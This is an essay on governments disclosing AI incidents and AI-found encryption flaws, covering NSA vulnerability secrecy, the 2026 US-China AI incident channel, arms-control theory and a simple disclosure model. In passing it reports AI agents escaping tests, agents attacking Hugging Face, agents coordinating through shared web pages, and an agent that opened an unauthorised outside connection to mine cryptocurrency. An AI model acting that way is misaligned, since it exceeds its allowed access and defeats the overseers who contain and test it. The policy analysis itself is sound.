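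The process became widely known after the April 2014 discovery of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, then the most popular encryption software. The bug let attackers read keys and passwords from a server's memory. Soghoian recalls that Bloomberg, citing two anonymous sources, reported that the NSA had known about the bug for at least two years and used it. The NSA denied this. Soghoian thinks the process favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of cryptography.

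Officials usually respond to a software flaw by telling the company that made the product, which can often issue a fix within weeks. This would not work well for attacks on the mathematics of encryption, because nobody owns the mathematics of an elliptic curve, and replacing it means changing millions of products from different makers. The 2026 findings also came from private companies, which already knew about the weaknesses and could probably have published them legally, so the government had to decide what to ask of those companies.

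The questions in the charter still apply. The affected algorithms may be among the most widely used in the world, and two companies found weaknesses within months, so others will probably find them too. The intelligence value could also be enormous, because the NSA might use the same weaknesses to read foreign messages while everyone else is still upgrading. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but an agency with that opportunity should not decide alone how long a weakness stays secret.

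Soghoian also asks whether the NSA found these weaknesses years ago and kept them secret. If it did, the country could have moved to new encryption slowly and cheaply had the agency disclosed them then. Whitehouse called the discovery new, which counts against the idea that the NSA already knew, though perhaps he meant only that it was new to Britain. Outsiders cannot settle the question, because the agency's code-breaking successes are among its most closely guarded secrets.

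A similar process for AI findings could begin with the NSA's proposed first look, then give a vote to NIST, the departments responsible for banks and hospitals, and a few cryptographers from outside the intelligence agencies. The voting members could decide in private and keep an attack secret for years. But they should decide separately when to warn the public that an algorithm needs replacing, and they should set a date to reconsider anything they withhold.

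## The US-China channel for AI incidents and trust between states

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on AI. A government could use such a channel to tell its main rival about an accident without telling the public. By early December neither government had published any rules for the channel, and there was no public sign that either had used it.

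### The September agreement

President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Economic officials from both countries had met in New York beforehand and discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans that included an emergency hotline. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) gives runaway agents as an example of the risks the two sides wanted to agree on.

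The two governments then published almost identical sentences, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", while China's State Council announced one "for AI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference is probably only one of vocabulary, but an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an ordinary commercial model is not a super intelligence.

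The published sentences leave most of the practical questions open:

- **What counts as an incident.** The word could cover an agent's escape from a test, the theft of a model's weights or the failure of a military system. It seems to leave out findings altogether.
- **Whether anyone has to report.** The governments agreed to establish a channel, but not to use it.
- **How soon a warning is due.** There is no deadline, not even a vague one like the "forthwith" in the 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents.
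- **Who answers, and what happens next.** EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

The Chinese side knew about these gaps. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, discussed them in October in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US-China AI dialogue in November will discuss"). A person close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that time had been very short in September, so the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The account called on both countries to define "major risk" and decide which events to report, how quickly and in how much detail. It also called for consequences if a government failed to report.

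The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a firmer duty in 1971, when they promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. That promise was easier to make than one about AI incidents, because a nuclear explosion is hard to hide and each side feared that the other might mistake it for an attack. A state rarely has such an urgent reason to explain an AI agent's escape from a test.

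### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' upcoming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, whose purposes included avoiding "a misunderstanding between our two systems". ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump had been less enthusiastic in September, when he said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

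Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It mentions neither the channel nor a session of the dialogue. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails and that Trump described a discussion of superintelligence. This is weak evidence of a new agreement, since the Chinese account mentions nothing similar. Trump told the wider summit the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

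No public account records a formal session of the dialogue in November. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a 24 November opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, was still discussing what the two sides should talk about next. It noted that the next dialogue was due that month but did not report that it had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

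The encryption weaknesses gave the governments an early opportunity to use the channel. Matishak and Martin describe a public statement by US agencies on 2 December, but no account shows whether the US warned China first. If it did not, it did not break the agreement, because the agreement covers only incidents and the weaknesses were findings.

A hotline also works only if the other side answers. The Pentagon said that China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis. This seems right, because officials who have already exchanged routine reports about minor accidents will find it easier to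 believe an alarming one.

### Who has to know before states act

An incident can push states towards an agreement only if the people who could make or demand one know about the incident.

Knowledge is private if only one government or company has it. A company with private knowledge can repair its own systems, but foreign governments have no reason to change anything. Keeping the knowledge private may also prevent the company's own government from acting. OpenAI's leaders did not understand the early signs before the Hugging Face break-in, so US officials could not have warned China about them even with a perfect communication channel.

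Two governments share knowledge of an incident when both know of it and each knows that the other does. After the Kyshtym explosion, the Soviet government knew what had happened and the CIA had reports of an accident, but neither side raised the subject, so no cooperation followed. When Britain and the United States protested privately in 1990 about Soviet germ weapons, they did not get the truth, but the protests did lead to visits by Western experts.

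Public knowledge lets voters, legislators, other companies and other states make demands of a government that would prefer to do nothing. After Chernobyl, governments of countries with contaminated fields had to answer to farmers and parents, and they adopted a treaty in five months. But publicity can also make a government more stubborn. After the American accusation about Sverdlovsk leaked in 1980, the Soviet government spent a decade defending its story about tainted meat.

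Public knowledge of AI incidents probably did much to bring about the 2026 channel. In the two months before the summit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British testing institute admitted that models had escaped their tests or acted against outsiders. ChinaTechNews.com describes weeks of growing calls for stricter regulation before the announcement. American and Chinese negotiators could discuss runaway agents without revealing secrets, because newspapers had already reported the examples. This evidence is only circumstantial, since both governments also wanted agreements to announce at the summit. But if OpenAI and the other companies had reported these incidents only to the NSA, it is hard to see why Chinese officials would have thought the matter urgent.

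### Transparency as a military risk

Political scientists disagree about how secrecy affects cooperation between states. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman begin by asking why rivals seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even though both should be able to gain from it, since building them often leaves both sides poorer and no safer.

Coe and Vaynman argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but the same information can show a rival where a state is weak or what to attack. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would like fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman support this with three cases that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries: Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, competition between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s,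 and the Cold War.

Iraq illustrates the problem. Inspectors needed to visit sensitive sites to confirm that Saddam Hussein had given up his banned weapons. But US intelligence also used the inspections to eavesdrop on the security services that protected him, so his fear of spying was justified. The US-Soviet agreements of 1972 avoided much of this difficulty by limiting missile launchers that satellites could count. These cases show that the problem is real, but they are weaker evidence of how often it is decisive, because Saddam also had other reasons to obstruct inspectors, such as wanting Iran to think he might still have the weapons.

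If the argument holds for AI, states will have great trouble agreeing on limits. To check that a rival had not trained a forbidden model, inspectors might need access to data centres, training records and perhaps weights. They could then learn enough to copy the rival's models or attack its data centres.

Even an honest incident report can reveal what a state wants to keep secret. If an American company reported that its agents had broken out through an unknown software flaw, China would learn something about the agents' hacking skill and about gaps in the company's monitoring. A Chinese company that described the computers involved in an accident might reveal that it had obtained chips covered by US export controls. This worry is acute because new American chip restrictions were already straining relations in November, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes.

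But a warning is easier to share than proof that a state is obeying a limit. A government that hears "agents in a test used shared web pages to coordinate" can check its own companies' tests for the same behaviour without inspecting the other country's data centre. If the warning is false, the government has lost only some time. Coe and Vaynman's argument is therefore stronger against a treaty limiting AI than against a channel for incidents. The vagueness of the September agreement fits their theory but is weak evidence for it, since the short negotiations and Trump's dislike of guardrails could also explain the vagueness.

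### Secrecy as a way to get more disclosure

In *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that states and companies often withhold information that would help an international body enforce its rules, because publishing it would expose spies, satellites or commercial secrets. They argue that states and companies will share more if the body can keep the information confidential, so a secretive organisation may produce more cooperation than an open one.

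Carnegie and Carson use statistics, interviews and archives to test this in four areas: nuclear proliferation, trade disputes, war crimes trials and foreign investment. The IAEA missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991, and afterwards became much more willing to accept and protect intelligence from its members. In February 1993 the United States showed the agency's board secret satellite pictures of a North Korean nuclear site in a closed meeting, and the board demanded an inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so better disclosure did not solve the problem. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had a rule that let governments give investigators intelligence as a lead, with a promise that it would not appear in court without their consent.

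The evidence that protection leads to more disclosure is persuasive, partly because the same pattern appears in very different fields. AI companies' willingness to share unreleased models with government testers in confidence also fits this pattern.

However, in the nuclear and war crimes cases, governments mostly supplied information about someone else's wrongdoing. The United States, for example, gained by exposing North Korea. With an AI incident, the government that knows most is usually the one that disclosure would embarrass, and protecting its sources would not make disclosure less embarrassing. Carnegie and Carson's argument might apply better if US intelligence discovered an accident at a Chinese company and wanted to warn others without revealing how it knew.

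The September channel also lacks an intermediary. When the United States gave pictures to the IAEA, it could hope that the agency would keep the details from North Korea. A warning to Beijing goes directly to the rival from which the United States most wants to keep the details.

An independent body could help with this by receiving full reports, removing the parts that exposed the sender and passing on a warning. US aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA instead of their regulator, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. But anonymity would be harder to protect for AI incidents, because only a handful of companies have frontier models, while there are thousands of pilots. A warning that "a Chinese developer" had lost control of a very capable agent would leave few candidates. Both governments would also have to trust the body's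 staff and computers, and the body would be an obvious target for spies.

### A small model of the choice

Suppose that a country's leading AI company has had an incident, and its government must decide whether to warn a rival. The choice depends on five quantities:

- *G* is the gain if the rival responds with joint precautions, such as securing its own tests.
- *t* is the probability that it responds this way, a rough measure of trust.
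- *F* is the extra harm to the government if it stays silent and the rival finds out.
- *p* is the probability that the rival finds out by itself.
- *C* is the cost of revealing the capability that the incident involved.

The government discloses if the expected gain from joint precautions plus the avoided cost of being found out is greater than the cost of revealing the capability:

*tG* + *pF* > *C*.

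All the numbers that follow are invented. Let *G* = 40, *F* = 50 and *C* = 30.

| Trust (*t*) | Chance of detection (*p*) | *tG* + *pF* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 20 + 5 = 25 | Stay silent |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 + 15 = 35 | Disclose |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 28 + 5 = 33 | Disclose |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 8 + 15 = 23 | Stay silent |

Better detection and more trust can each change the decision, and each can partly make up for a lack of the other. The formula implies that the government discloses when *p* is greater than (*C* − *tG*)/*F*. That threshold is 0.2 when trust is 0.5 and 0.44 when trust is 0.2. When trust is 0.8, the government would disclose even if it had no chance of being caught.

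Distrust may do more damage than the table suggests. A government already expected to lie has less reputation to lose, which lowers *F*. If *F* fell from 50 to 30 while trust was 0.2, the chance of detection would have to exceed 0.73. Distrust may also raise *C*, because a hostile rival is more likely to exploit what it learns. But the formula understates the incentive to disclose when detection is likely. A government that is going to be found out, as the Soviet leadership was close to being by the third day after Chernobyl, will lose its secret anyway, so it gains less than *C* by staying silent.

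The government's payoff also depends on the form of the warning. Suppose that 18 of the 30 points in *C* come from what the rival learns and 12 come from publicity, such as lawsuits, embarrassment and criminals copying the method. In the first row of the table, publishing everything leaves the government 5 points worse off than silence. A full confidential report lowers *C* to 18, which leaves the government 7 points better off than silence. A brief confidential alert with no technical detail might lower *C* to 8 and *G* to 25. The government would then be 9.5 points better off than silence, assuming the alert is enough to avoid a later charge of concealment.

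These figures favour the brief alert, but they leave out public pressure. If publicity made a binding agreement possible and doubled *G* from 40 to 80, publishing everything would leave the government 15 points ahead. A government that does not want a binding agreement would value one differently.

Findings are much harder to get disclosed than incidents. A secret way of breaking encryption leaves no trace abroad, and revealing it gives away a powerful tool for spying. With *p* = 0.05 and *C* = 80, 40 + 2.5 is far less than 80, so the government stays silent even if it is certain that its rival will cooperate, and more trust alone would not change its decision.

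A state gives up less by telling a rival about a weakness if the rival is close to finding it too. On 30 November, researchers at universities in Finland and China reported that Chinese AI models had helped them find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. These flaws were not necessarily as hard to find as the secret weaknesses, but AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes the result as a sign of China's capabilities in the field. An American official who expects China to find the weaknesses within months should place less value on keeping them from China. But no official can be sure what a rival has already found with its unreleased models.

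### What each side cannot see

American researchers can download many of the best Chinese models and test them on their own computers, as CAISI has done. Chinese researchers cannot do the same with closed American models, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. If a US company reports that a new model is under control, the Chinese government has to trust the company, find a way around the restrictions or try to steal the model. The US government also keeps its own tests secret, which makes such reports even harder to check.

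Chinese officials complain about exclusion. When a journalist asked on 16 November about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries, Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that states should not form closed, exclusive circles, according to Zeng (2026), in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*. She was objecting to alliances rather than secret models, but both leave China relying on what American officials choose to tell it. Arguing for openness also suits China while its companies are behind, and they might share their own models less freely if they took the lead.

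China is at least as secretive about its own accidents. In April 2003 the authorities said Beijing had 37 cases of SARS, a new and deadly lung disease. A military doctor told journalists that the true number was much higher, and soon afterwards the official count rose to 339. The outbreak led states to revise the International Health Regulations in 2005. The new rules require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, and allow the organisation to follow up unofficial reports.

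Those rules are clearer than anything in the AI agreement, but they did not guarantee openness. In early January 2020 China was in contact with the organisation about a new pneumonia in Wuhan. The Associated Press later reported that government laboratories had decoded the virus but withheld its genetic sequence for more than a week, until a laboratory in Shanghai published it without permission. Other countries needed the sequence to make tests. A state can truthfully report an incident through a confidential channel and still leave out the information the recipient needs most.

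Chinese law may give Beijing more AI incidents to report than Washington has. Since November 2025, operators of Chinese networks have had to report larger cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours. The US federal government imposes no comparable general duty to report AI incidents, so it may not learn of one until the company announces it. Chinese researchers also sometimes disclose accidents without government involvement. A team linked to Alibaba wrote in a technical paper that an agent in training had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Papers like this are more useful to outsiders than an official assurance, because other engineers can look for the same behaviour in their own systems.

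### Can confidential disclosure replace public disclosure?

The best historical case for private exchanges is probably the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. The two navies' warships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding. The agreement set rules for ships and aircraft, and naval officers met every year to review complaints. In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones counted the lack of publicity among the reasons it worked. Officers could admit mistakes without starting a political quarrel, and the meetings continued even when relations between the governments were very bad.

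But sailors on both sides had seen each collision, so the other navy could use its photographs and logs to disprove an officer's false account. Most AI incidents have no second witness, so a confidential report about one depends much more on trust. Companies or governments may tell their rival that the problem is small and fixed, and nobody outside can correct them. If OpenAI's first, incomplete account of why its agents attacked Hugging Face had gone only to Beijing, METR might never have corrected it.

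Confidential disclosure works well in the first hours of an incident, when the facts are uncertain and an attacker could still use the flaw. It also suits near misses whose main lesson is technical, and details that would help someone repeat an attack. In these cases, publication may add danger without helping many people, and insisting on it could lead a state to tell its rival nothing.

Confidential disclosure between governments is a poor substitute for public disclosure when people outside government have to act. Hugging Face's customers, for example, needed to change their passwords, which neither government could do for them. Confidential disclosure also leaves out other countries. A warning between Washington and Beijing doesn't help a Brazilian hospital that runs the same model unless one of the two governments passes it on. Yuyuan Tantian's commentary called for more countries to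 have a voice in AI governance, which is a reasonable demand even if it also serves Chinese diplomacy.

Two rival governments can share an interest in keeping their own citizens uninformed. Both want to stay ahead in AI, and publicity about a serious accident could lead to demands for limits that neither wants. They might exchange warnings for years without feeling much pressure to prevent the accidents. Without public knowledge, the decision whether to seek an agreement stays with the officials who have the most to lose from admitting a mistake. Public knowledge doesn't guarantee an agreement, though, as many failed arms talks have shown.

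The channel would be more useful if the two governments agreed to follow each confidential warning with a public one. Each could send a short alert within, say, three days and publish an unclassified account within six months, leaving out details that would help an attacker. They could start with escapes from tests, because US companies have already described several publicly and China would learn little from another. Neither government could easily check that the other was reporting everything. Still, if a journalist or a foreign victim later exposed an incident that a government had not reported, that government would have broken a specific promise, which it would not have done under the September agreement.
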